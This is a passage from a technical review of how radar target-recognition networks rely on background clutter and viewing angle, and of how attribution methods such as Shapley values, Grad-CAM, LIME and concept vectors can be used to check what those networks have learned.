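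Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that learning to fill in missing parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about terrain texture. In the new scenes, hiding the background improved SARATR-X by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, compared with 8 points for ConvNeXt. This fits the idea that SARATR-X relies on the background at least as much as ConvNeXt does, but the difference is small. SARATR-X's lower overall scores are weaker evidence, because the dataset's official results rank the two networks in the opposite order.

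### New viewing angles and incomplete libraries

The depression angle, like the background, can change between a test and an operation. Shaya also trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and tested them on the remaining angles. Each network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles.

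Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45, compared with 83% to 89% for networks trained at a single angle and tested at that angle. Results varied widely even at the same 15-degree gap. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45, but one trained at 45 scored only 41.6% at 60.

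Geometry explains some of this. A vehicle two metres high casts a shadow of 7.5 metres at 15 degrees, 3.5 at 30, 2 at 45 and 1.2 at 60. Layover, the displacement of high points towards the radar, grows from 0.5 metres to 3.5 over the same range. Shadows therefore change fastest at shallow angles, and layover at steep ones. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflections all change fastest at steep angles, which might be why 60 degrees is so hard to reach, but this is wrong for shadows.

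Training at more angles did not help. For the test at 45 degrees, training at both 30 and 60 gave 71.3%, almost the same as 30 alone, and training at 15 and 30 gave only 63.9%. The total number of images was fixed, so every image at a distant angle replaced a more useful one. A developer with many more images at every angle might get a different result.

Armed forces usually have an incomplete reference library, the labelled images that a system learns from or compares new images with. They may have images of their own vehicles from every angle but of an adversary's from only a few. Shaya imitated this by giving a network images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of 10 others at only one, then testing it on all 40 at the angle missing for those 10.

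| Gap in angle | Accuracy if all types lack the test angle | Accuracy on 10 missing types if the other 30 have it | Missing types taken for one of the 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

So filling in most of the library made recognition of the missing vehicles worse. Shaya thinks the network learns to use the look of an angle as a clue to the vehicle type, so it takes an image that looks as though it came from 60 degrees to show one of the vehicles seen at 60 degrees in training. This is another shortcut, and overall accuracy could easily hide it, because the network still scored 68.6% on the 30 library types at the largest gap.

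Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded which vehicle the network chose, and the results include no confidence scores. A network with 40 possible answers has to choose one, even if it gives that answer a low probability.

An older US Air Force case involved an overconfident experimental recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks about it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official. Air & Space Forces Magazine also carried the story in December 2021. The program had worked well on one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was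 confident that it was right 90% of the time. He blamed the training data.

This is weak evidence about the cause. It rests on a general's spoken summary, which included a rough figure but not the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once. Nothing in it suggests that the program relied on the background. But it illustrates why an operator cannot use a network's own confidence as a warning that conditions have changed.

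The radar operator always knows the viewing angle. Shaya proposes comparing it with the angle of the nearest library entry for each candidate vehicle and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. This limit could go into the system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. An unfamiliar background is harder to guard against because no instrument measures how far the grass differs from the grass in the training set.

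### Dividing the score among target, clutter and shadow

When a network needs the vehicle and the clutter together, covering one region at a time cannot determine how to divide the credit between them. Attribution methods divide a network's output score among parts of its input. One of them uses the Shapley value, which was designed in cooperative game theory to share a team's winnings fairly among its members.

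The calculation adds the regions to an empty image one after another and records how much each raises the score when it arrives. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For region i it is

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

Here n is the number of regions, R is any group of regions without i, |R| is the number of regions in R, and v is the network's score when only the named regions are visible. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in R come before i. With three regions in total, this fraction is 1/3 when R is empty or has two regions, and 1/6 when R has one.

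Suppose a network gives the following scores to "T-72" for an image of a T-72, where T is the target, C the clutter and S the shadow:

| Visible | none | T | C | S | T, C | T, S | C, S | T, C, S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The three Shapley values are then

φ(T) = (4 − 0)/3 + (9 − 3)/6 + (5 − 1)/6 + (10 − 4)/3 = 5

φ(C) = (3 − 0)/3 + (9 − 4)/6 + (4 − 1)/6 + (10 − 5)/3 = 4

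φ(S) = (1 − 0)/3 + (5 − 4)/6 + (4 − 3)/6 + (10 − 9)/3 = 1

The Shapley values add up to the full score of 10, so clutter gets 40% of the credit. The target scores 4 alone and clutter scores 3, but together they score 9, which is 2 more than the sum. The Shapley value splits this extra 2 equally between them. The equal split is a convention, but a well-supported one, because no other way of dividing the score satisfies the same set of fairness conditions.

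Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, applied this method to eight networks on MSTAR. They used an existing set of outlines to separate target, shadow and clutter, and set v to the network's raw score for the correct vehicle, before conversion to a probability. Clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit. For A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar, the shares were 35.9% for clutter, 44.5% for the target and 19.6% for shadow. For ConvNeXt-Tiny they were 49.7%, 27.4% and 23.0%. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%, so picking the network with the best accuracy would have selected the one that relied most on clutter.

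For A-ConvNet, the target's Shapley value was negative on the four vehicle types that stand out least from their surroundings. This means that, on average, adding the vehicle to the image lowered the score for the right answer.

Li and colleagues then looked for what the networks were using. One candidate was the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the target with that of the clutter. In the training images, it ranges from 9.3 decibels for the BTR-70, whose pixels are about 2.9 times as bright as the ground, to 16.7 decibels for the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, whose pixels are about 6.9 times as bright. The values are almost the same in the test images, and the order of the ten vehicles is the same apart from one tie. A network could therefore use this ratio to narrow down the vehicle type without recognising any of the vehicle's parts.

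To test this, the researchers gave each image a new ratio, drawn at random between 11 and 14 decibels, by making the clutter brighter or darker. For example, an image at 9 decibels with a new ratio of 12 needs its clutter multiplied by 10^(−3/20), or about 0.71. This removes the link between brightness and vehicle type but preserves the texture of the clutter.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clutter's share, original images | Clutter's share, ratios evened out |
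| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 6.6% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 11.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 45.3% |

A-ConvNet had mostly been using brightness. The larger networks hardly changed, and Li and colleagues conclude that they had memorised the texture of the clutter instead. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the largest networks were also pretrained on photographs and differ from the small ones in structure. The change also lowered test accuracy, from 95.7% to 90.3% for A-ConvNet and from 92.8% to 77.6% for EfficientNet-B0.

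All these shares depend on the baseline, the pixels that stand in for a region when it is "absent". If the baseline is black and the shadow is already black, removing the shadow changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0 whether or not the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore filled absent regions with weak random noise that does not resemble target, shadow or clutter. Even then, an "empty" image did not score 0 for every vehicle, and the total to be divided among the regions varied with the network, the vehicle and the baseline, so they reported percentages. A clutter share of 35.9% is best read as a comparison with other networks under the same baseline, not as the proportion of correct answers that depend on clutter.

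### Remedies

The most direct remedy is segmentation, which cuts out the vehicle and discards the rest. Zhou's team did this in 2018 with an automatic method and reported better results than earlier networks, even at quite different depression angles. But segmentation needs an accurate outline for each new image, and the outline can reveal the vehicle's size and shape. Segmentation also would not have made the networks accurate in Shaya's new scenes, where a crude version raised accuracy only to 30.8%. The best published result on that test for networks using the same kind of image is 33.6%.

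Another remedy keeps the background but varies it so that it no longer predicts the target's class. Geng and colleagues cut MSTAR's images of empty terrain into 1,159 pieces showing trees, roads, streams, car parks and other ground. They split 175 of these into a training pool and a test pool and pasted them behind the vehicles. By Shaya's account, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when only the test images had new clutter. Training on varied clutter made the network robust to the change. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) also used MSTAR's empty terrain to test how much its method of varying the training images reduces the effect of clutter.

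Pasting in new backgrounds is easy and seems to work, but the evidence is limited because the new clutter comes from the same radar and the same data collection as the vehicles. A pasted background also lacks the echoes that would bounce between a real vehicle and that ground. For both reasons, robustness to pasted car parks may not carry over to real ones.

Causal regularisation changes the loss instead of the images. Regularisation means adding a term to the loss that discourages some unwanted behaviour, here letting the background influence the answer. A simple version would be

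total loss = L + μ (p − p′)²

where p is the probability of the right answer on the original image, p′ is the probability for the same vehicle on a different background, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example of the tank on dark grass, the network that used the grass gave 0.95 at the old site and 0.44 at the new one. With μ = 1, its total loss is 0.05 + 0.26 = 0.31. A network that ignores the grass gives 0.80 at both sites and has a total loss of 0.22, so training now favours it.

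Published methods are more elaborate, and Shaya cites one by Dong and colleagues from 2023. The earlier studies Shaya reviews on background bias and its remedies all use MSTAR, which has a single grass field, so they do not show whether any remedy still works when the scene really changes. Shaya suggests comparing several remedies on ATRNet-STAR but has not yet done so. In the meantime, training one network on backgrounds alone and another on vehicles alone would at least reveal the problem, though it would require two extra training runs per test.

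### When the background is legitimate evidence

Removing the background may also discard useful information. People recognise objects faster in the places where they expect them, and a ship's location can be a sensible clue to its type. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Belloni and colleagues add a physical reason to keep the background, which is that some of the bright points around a vehicle are multipath echoes from the vehicle itself and carry information about its height. A network that uses these points is therefore using the target, even though they lie outside its outline.

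This objection is right in principle but does not explain the results on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. Those networks had mostly learned where the collectors happened to put each vehicle. Multipath echoes should be strongest near the vehicle, yet on MSTAR a distant frame of ground was almost as informative as a much larger area. Some of the vehicle's own echoes should also remain when it is moved to a new scene, but the background-only network lost nearly all its accuracy.

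Relying on context is easier to defend when the target is linked to its background by a cause that will persist, such as a heavy launcher's need for firm ground. An adversary can still break the link by parking the launcher somewhere unusual or placing a decoy where one would be expected. Geirhos and colleagues report that people cope better than networks when the usual context is missing.

An analyst may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the analyst looks at the site alone and puts the odds of a launcher at 5 to 1. A recogniser then outputs odds of 20 to 1, and the analyst multiplies these to get 100 to 1. But if the recogniser got a factor of 5 from the same site and only 4 from the vehicle, the correct odds are 20 to 1. The analyst could avoid the mistake by leaving the site out of one of the two estimates, but only if someone has established how much the recogniser relies on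 it.

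## Heat maps of the image areas behind a decision

Shapley values can show how much a recogniser relies on the site around a target, but someone has to outline the regions first. A heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, needs no outlines. It gives every pixel or small patch of the image its own value, which software displays as a colour over the image. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024), count such maps among the most popular ways to explain a network. The methods for making them compute different things, so two maps of the same decision can disagree without either containing a mistake.

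### Gradient sensitivity

The simplest map shows which pixel would move the score most if it changed slightly. Training already calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and much the same calculation gives the slope of the score with respect to every pixel. The value for pixel i is

S(i) = | ∂f(x) / ∂x(i) |

where x is the image and f(x) is the score for the chosen class.

Suppose a network's score for "tank" is 3a + 4b, where a is the brightness of the turret and b is the brightness of the gun barrel. With a = 2 and b = 1, the score is 10, and the turret contributes 6 of those points. A heat map based on slopes nevertheless marks the barrel as more important, because its slope is 4 and the turret's is 3. If a tree then hides the barrel, b falls to 0 and the whole score of 6 comes from the turret, but the map still marks the barrel most strongly because the slopes have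 not changed.

Svenmarck and colleagues note that sensitivity analysis can mark parts of an object that are hidden from view. The map correctly shows what would raise the score, but an analyst usually wants to know what produced it. A variant, Input×Gradient, multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, which gives 6 for the turret and 0 for the hidden barrel.

Slopes can also be zero where the evidence is strongest. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1 and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 2 the slope is 0, so both the gradient map and Input×Gradient leave the pixel blank, although it accounts for the whole score. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the real image:

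IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the brightness of 2 gives 1, the full score. In general, the values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

The drawback is that the result depends on the baseline, as with Shapley values. Wherever the image matches the baseline, x(i) − x′(i) is 0, so a black baseline again gives a radar shadow no credit. Bauer and colleagues warn about this and suggest other methods for studying shadows, including plain gradients and Input×Gradient. Plain gradients make sense here, but Input×Gradient seems a strange choice. It multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, which is near 0 in a shadow, so the shadow still gets almost no credit unless earlier processing has moved black away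 from 0.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and shares it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron passes its share, or relevance, to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. The relevance of input i is

R(i) = Σⱼ [ a(i) w(i,j) / Σₖ a(k) w(k,j) ] × R(j)

where a(i) is the value of input i, w(i,j) is the weight that connects it to neuron j in the next layer, and R(j) is that neuron's relevance. If a neuron has inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 3 and 4, the contributions are 6 and 4, so a relevance of 10 splits into 6 and 4. The tank example uses the same numbers:

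| Gun barrel | Score | Gradient for turret, barrel | Relevance of turret, barrel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible (b = 1) | 10 | 3, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Hidden (b = 0) | 6 | 3, 4 | 6, 0 |

Svenmarck and colleagues explain that the method avoids marking hidden parts because it accounts for both whether a feature is present and how the model reacts to it.

Negative weights can make the shares larger than the relevance being divided. With inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and −5, the contributions are 6 and −5, which add up to 1. A relevance of 1 then splits into 6 and −5, and the shares grow without limit as the sum approaches 0. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately. Each choice produces a somewhat different map, so developers should state which rule they used in an explanation.

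Relevance maps also tend to be diffuse. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) compares one with a Grad-CAM map, which comes from a network's last convolutional layer. The relevance map spreads influence widely across a photograph, while the Grad-CAM map concentrates it on the subject. Someone checking whether a radar recogniser relies on clutter could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two maps.

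### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, dates from a 2017 paper by Selvaraju and colleagues. It uses feature maps, the grids of responses that each filter in a layer produces as it slides across the image. For each feature map, it averages the slope of the class score over the whole grid and uses that average as a weight. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, write the weight of feature map k as

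w(k) = (1/G²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂A(i,j,k)

where y is the class score, A(i,j,k) is the response at row i and column j of the map, and G is the number of cells along each side. The heat map is then

H(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ w(k) A(i,j,k))

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns. One has a 4 at the top left and the other has a 6 at the bottom right, with zeros elsewhere. Their weights for "tank" are 0.5 and −0.5, so the weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right. The last step sets negative values to 0, so the heat map shows only the 2. If the top left is a turret and the bottom right is a shadow that looks like a truck's, the analyst sees a mark on the turret and no sign that the shadow counted more against "tank" than the turret counted for it.

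Averaging the slopes can also make the heat map highlight the wrong place. For example, a two-by-two feature map might have a 4 at the top left and another at the bottom right, while the score depends only on the top left. The slope is 2 there and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM marks both corners with a 2. A later method, HiResCAM, multiplies each response by its own slope and correctly gives 8 and 0. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023) describes HiResCAM as a location-aware alternative to Grad-CAM.

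Neither method can show much detail at the last layer, where the grid is small. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) examines a network that searches radio-telescope data for signs of alien technology. The last layer's 8 by 8 map was too coarse to locate a thin signal, so the researcher moved to an earlier layer with a 16 by 16 map. On a radar image 128 pixels square, each cell of an 8 by 8 map covers 16 by 16 pixels. A vehicle 45 pixels long spans about three cells, and the cells along its edge contain both vehicle and ground. Each cell's value also depends on pixels outside the cell, so Grad-CAM is poorly suited to separating a target from the clutter next to it.

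Grad-CAM may also fail to highlight every object when an image contains several of the same kind, according to *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023). For example, a heat map of a vehicle park could miss some of the vehicles that the network had used.

### LIME and other methods that alter the image

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to weights or slopes. It divides an image into patches, makes many copies with different patches hidden, and records the network's score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to those scores:

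g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here zₖ is 1 if patch k is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and φₖ is the importance that the map displays. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies, where f(z) is the network's score and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

For the T-72 image in the Shapley example, the copies are the eight combinations of visible target (T), clutter (C) and shadow (S). If all eight count equally, the best fit to their scores is

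g = −0.5 + 5T + 4C + 1S

This formula is off by half a point on every copy because it only adds, so it cannot represent the extra 2 points from target and clutter appearing together. The best fit also depends on how the copies are weighted. If only the whole image and the three copies with one region hidden count, the best fit is −2 + 6T + 5C + 1S, and clutter is worth 5 instead of 4.

With 50 patches there are more than a million billion possible copies, so LIME uses a random sample, and a second run can give a different map. LIME also has to fill the hidden patches with something, so it has the same baseline problem as integrated gradients. KernelSHAP extends LIME by choosing the weights so that the importances approximate Shapley values, but the user still has to choose the patches and the fill.

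Occlusion, an even simpler method, covers one small patch of the image at a time and records how much the score drops. Like other removal tests, it can miss information that appears in two places, so both places may be blank on the map.

### Radar studies

In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that classified 97.6% of MSTAR images correctly. By Shaya's account, they found from the heat maps that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. They also used outlines to isolate parts of the images, and reported 97.2% accuracy from the target alone and 77.0% from the shadow alone. Clutter was therefore hardly needed for a high score, and the network's reliance on it could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

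Four years later, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for High Frequency Physics and Radar Techniques, reached the opposite conclusion on the same dataset. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* reports that their network used only information from the target and none from the clutter.

Both findings could be true, since separately trained networks can learn different features. But heat maps can't easily show that clutter plays "no role". Suppose a vehicle fills a square of 45 by 45 pixels in an image 128 pixels square, and each background pixel matters a tenth as much as each vehicle pixel. If the colour scale runs up to the strongest pixel, the background would look almost blank. Yet it would supply 41% of the total importance, because it has about 14,400 pixels and the vehicle has only about 2,000. Grad-CAM would also hide any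 clutter that counted against the chosen class. Li and colleagues used Shapley values to test eight MSTAR networks and found that clutter received at least 27% of the credit in all of them, so it would be surprising if Panati's network ignored it completely. Swapping the clutter in the test images and measuring accuracy again would be a more direct check.

Bauer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories made the broadest comparison. They trained six networks on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle and tested them on real images, where accuracy ranged from 87% to 94%. They then applied nine methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP, to each network on 400 images, producing 54 maps per image.

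For an M35 truck, all nine methods put a bright mark at what seems to be the tip of the vehicle. Most maps concentrated on the target more than on the shadow, although the difference was smaller for MnasNet, a small network. KernelSHAP's maps were noisy because its square patches often covered both vehicle and ground, while occlusion's were much cleaner.

To check the maps, the researchers altered random groups of pixels and measured how well the drop in score matched the importance the map gave each group. The results depended on both the method and the network. Feature ablation, which covers blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, produced maps that looked faithful for all six networks. Deconvolution, an older method that runs a network's filters in reverse, did so for only two, and plain gradients did so for none. Feature ablation may have had an advantage because, like the check, it measures what happens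 when pixels change.

Bauer and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best for radar recognition and recommend using several. This is sensible, but agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's results show that similar methods produce similar maps, so three gradient methods may agree only because they share a weakness.

Sun and colleagues tried to design better heat maps for radar. They trained a network on 4,000 satellite radar images of aircraft and three kinds of ship. Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the background, which they think happened because it was designed for ordinary photographs. Their method, MS-CAM, keeps separate slopes for each position and multiplies each feature map by the radar image. In a comparison on 14 images, its maps covered nearly the whole target.

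Whether a heat map covers the target is a questionable measure of its success, since the network may have been using the background. Multiplying the network's weights by the image also favours bright pixels, which in radar images of ships usually belong to the ship. Suppose the weights are 1 for the sea and 0.2 for the ship, and the brightness values are 0.05 for the sea and 0.9 for the ship. The products are 0.05 and 0.18, so the map would show the ship more than three times as strongly as the sea, although the network relied mainly on the sea.

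Research papers still use heat maps as supporting evidence in this way. In *FSCE*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show Grad-CAM maps that concentrate on the target and take them as a sign that their network handles speckle noise better. Cui, Yang and colleagues are more cautious in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*, noting that such a map is static and shows which regions matter to the current decision, but not how those regions vary.

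### Sonar, infrared and video

Sonar studies have found the same reliance on background. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Nambiar, 2024) applies LIME to sonar images that include mines. *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image classification* (Basha and Nambiar, 2025) describes a network trained on about 2,500 real and simulated images of ships, planes, mines, people and empty seafloor. The network reached 99% accuracy, but the LIME maps highlighted the texture of the seabed.

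The researchers then trained a network with an extra loss term that rewards it for having similar internal responses to two object images of the same class, and different responses to an object image and an image of empty seafloor. Accuracy stayed at 99%, and in the examples shown, the areas highlighted by LIME moved from the seafloor to the objects.

This is a good use of heat maps because they revealed a difference between two networks with almost the same test score. The maps do not show that the retrained network would work better elsewhere, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images and Basha and Nambiar tested neither network on a new seabed. They are also the main evidence that the reliance has gone, so any fault in LIME would affect that conclusion.

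*Explainable AI Methods for Underwater Mine Warfare* (Richard, Habonneau and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on sonar images. According to Basha and Nambiar's summary, methods that alter the image did better than those that work backwards through the network, and their maps were consistent with how human operators reason. That makes the maps plausible, but a network can reach the same answer as an operator for different reasons. Plausible maps also may not help operators. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), such maps did not improve mine classification.

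*Benchmarking Vision Transformers and CNNs for Thermal Photovoltaic Fault Detection* (2025), a civilian study, compares heat maps for infrared images of faulty solar panels with what thermal physics predicts. This is possible because a fault such as a failed diode has a known heat pattern. A vehicle's heat pattern varies more, depending on whether the engine has been running and how long the sun has shone on the hull. The solar-panel study also used only images that the network had classified correctly. Bauer and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that the map for a wrong answer can look much like the map for a right one.

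A network that processes video may respond to how something looks or to how it moves, and an ordinary relevance map combines the two. One way to separate them is to make a second map from a clip that repeats a single frame, so that nothing moves. If a pixel has a relevance of 10 in the real clip and 7 in the frozen one, motion accounts for about 3. However, some of the difference may arise because the frozen clip is an unusual input.

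DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes Selective Relevance, a tool that Cardiff University, IBM and the US Army Research Laboratory developed for this purpose. It highlights relevance that changes from frame to frame. In a video of an explosion, it marked the blast's origin and parts of the debris cloud's leading edge as relevant for their motion, and other debris as relevant for its appearance. The developers ran it with several video networks and rated it at technology readiness level 3 to 4 out of 9, roughly laboratory demonstration. It could show an operator that a network had reacted to a moving dust cloud instead of the vehicle in front of the cloud.

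### Checking maps with random weights

A heat map should depend on what the network has learned. Researchers can test this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues introduced such checks in 2018 and, as Bauer and colleagues recount, found that some widely used methods depended on neither the weights nor the training data. Those methods can act as edge detectors, tracing an object's outline whether or not the network recognises the object.

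The problem persists in newer methods. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports a correlation between maps before and after randomisation of 1.000 for Eigen-CAM and 0.920 for LayerCAM, so their maps barely changed although the network could no longer classify anything. Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern in a layer's responses and does not use the class score, which probably explains its result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf argued in 2020 that many methods with modified rules for working backwards through the network, a family that includes layer-wise relevance propagation, are also unfaithful.

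Grad-CAM has a better record, but its maps are not guaranteed to depend on the weights a network has learned. They did in *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of diseased leaves, but *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* warns that Grad-CAM can produce convincing maps from a randomised model. Developers therefore need to check for this dependence on their own network and images.

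This check is especially relevant to radar, where a vehicle is usually much brighter than the ground. Even a filter with random weights tends to respond most strongly to bright pixels, so a map that highlights the vehicle may show only that the vehicle is bright. A map that passes the check depends on what the network learned, but it may still describe that incorrectly.

### Deletion and insertion

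Deletion and insertion tests check whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the usual procedure. In a deletion test, software removes patches from most to least important and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a larger area is better.

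Deletion and insertion areas mean little without a comparison, such as removing or adding pixels in random order. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM clearly outperformed random order, with a deletion area of 0.081 against 0.211 and an insertion area of 0.888 against 0.605. Two methods in *AgroVisNet* had higher insertion areas, 0.932 and 0.925, but random order scored 0.902. The leaves fill most of each image, so almost any set of pixels lets the network recognise the disease. MSTAR may have a similar problem, because information about the vehicle type is spread across the clutter.

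Deletion also penalises detailed maps. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports that a finely structured map did worse than most others on medical images. Its most important pixels were scattered, and removing scattered pixels damages an image less than removing one solid block. A heat map of a radar image that correctly picked out a dozen separate reflecting points might score worse than a vague blob for the same reason.

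The choice of fill for deleted pixels is another difficulty. If software replaces them with black, a radar network may process the area as shadow, and its score could change because of the added shadow rather than the missing vehicle. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses noise matched to each image, which should reduce the problem but cannot ensure that the network processes the result as a natural image.

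That study also tries to avoid the need for such tests. Its network first chooses a mask and then classifies only what the mask leaves visible, so the hidden pixels cannot directly affect the classification. This is an advantage over a map made after the classification. But if the part that chooses the mask can see the whole image, the background could still influence the mask's shape, which could carry information about the class.

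Inserting a known signal gives the tester something closer to a right answer to check the map against. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* mapped a clean image with Grad-CAM, added an artificial signal, mapped the image again and subtracted the first map from the second. To pass, the difference had to be at least 1.3 times as strong along the signal's path as along the paths of other signals, a threshold set before the test was run. A further test erased the marked area to see whether the score dropped. Radar engineers could similarly insert a simulated vehicle into a real image of empty terrain, though the network might react to flaws in the simulation.

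### Location without meaning

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows where the evidence lies but not which property of that place the network used. A highlighted turret could mean that the network used the turret's shape, its brightness, its distance from the shadow or an echo that bounced off the ground. A network might also compare the vehicle's brightness with that of the grass. The map would then split that comparison between two places without showing that they are connected.

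*Using Convolutional Neural Networks for Relative Pose Estimation of a Non-Cooperative Spacecraft* (2021) illustrates the problem. Its network estimates a satellite's orientation from infrared images. Grad-CAM showed that, on one side of the satellite, the network gave much weight to the solar panels. The researchers could only speculate about why it confused some orientations. They suggested that the panels look symmetrical, and also noticed that the panels' supports lost heat more slowly and were visible through them. The map fits explanations based on shape and on temperature equally well.

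The same ambiguity affects the clutter in MSTAR. Heat maps could have marked the same grass for both A-ConvNet, which mostly used the grass's brightness, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which seems to have used its texture. The difference appeared only when Li and colleagues changed the brightness without changing the texture.

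## Finding out what a learned feature represents

Heat maps show only where the evidence for a decision lies, but other techniques try to identify the pattern itself. A good test of these techniques is whether they can determine if a network that labels an image "T-72" uses the tank's gun barrel. This requires finding activity inside the network that tracks barrels and then showing that the T-72 score depends on it, but most techniques do only the first.

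### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation generates an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the goal as

x* = arg max f(x)

where f(x) is the neuron's response to image x. Software starts from a grey or random image, calculates the slope of the response with respect to every pixel, and takes repeated steps of size η uphill:

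x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

This resembles training, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed.

A simple example is an edge filter whose three rows are each (−1, 0, 1). The slope of its weighted sum with respect to each pixel is the weight over that pixel. If every pixel starts at 0.5, the step size η is 0.1 and brightness must stay between 0 and 1, each row becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) after one step and (0, 0.5, 1) after five, which is recognisably an edge. The middle column keeps its starting value because its weight is 0, so a search that started from noise would leave noise there.

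The response of a neuron deep in a network has many peaks, and the steps climb only to a nearby one. Svenmarck and colleagues explain that the images often look unnatural because a class may use many aspects of the same object and the meaningful information is spread out. An image generated for "T-72" might contain pieces of several turrets and barrels at different angles. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) also reports repetitive patterns and artefacts, and uses statistics of real images to guide the search. The resulting images are easier to recognise, but some of their realism comes from those statistics rather than from the neuron.

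For a radar network, even a perfect result would be a pattern of bright points that few people could identify. A barrel-like streak in that pattern would suggest that the neuron responds to barrels, but not that the network's T-72 score depends on the neuron.

### Concept vectors

Concept vectors start from a property that a person has named. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). For gun barrels, the procedure is:

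1. Collect images with a barrel and images without one.
2. Run them through the network and record one layer's activity for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the barrel images. A simpler method, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) also describes, subtracts the average recording of one set from that of the other.
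4. For each T-72 image, calculate S = ∇h(a) · v, where a is the layer's activity and h(a) is the T-72 score that later layers compute from it. If S is positive, a small push in the barrel direction raises the score.
5. Report the fraction of T-72 images with a positive S, known as the TCAV score, and compare it with the scores for vectors made from randomly chosen images.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) counts a concept as related to a class if its TCAV score differs significantly from those of random concepts.

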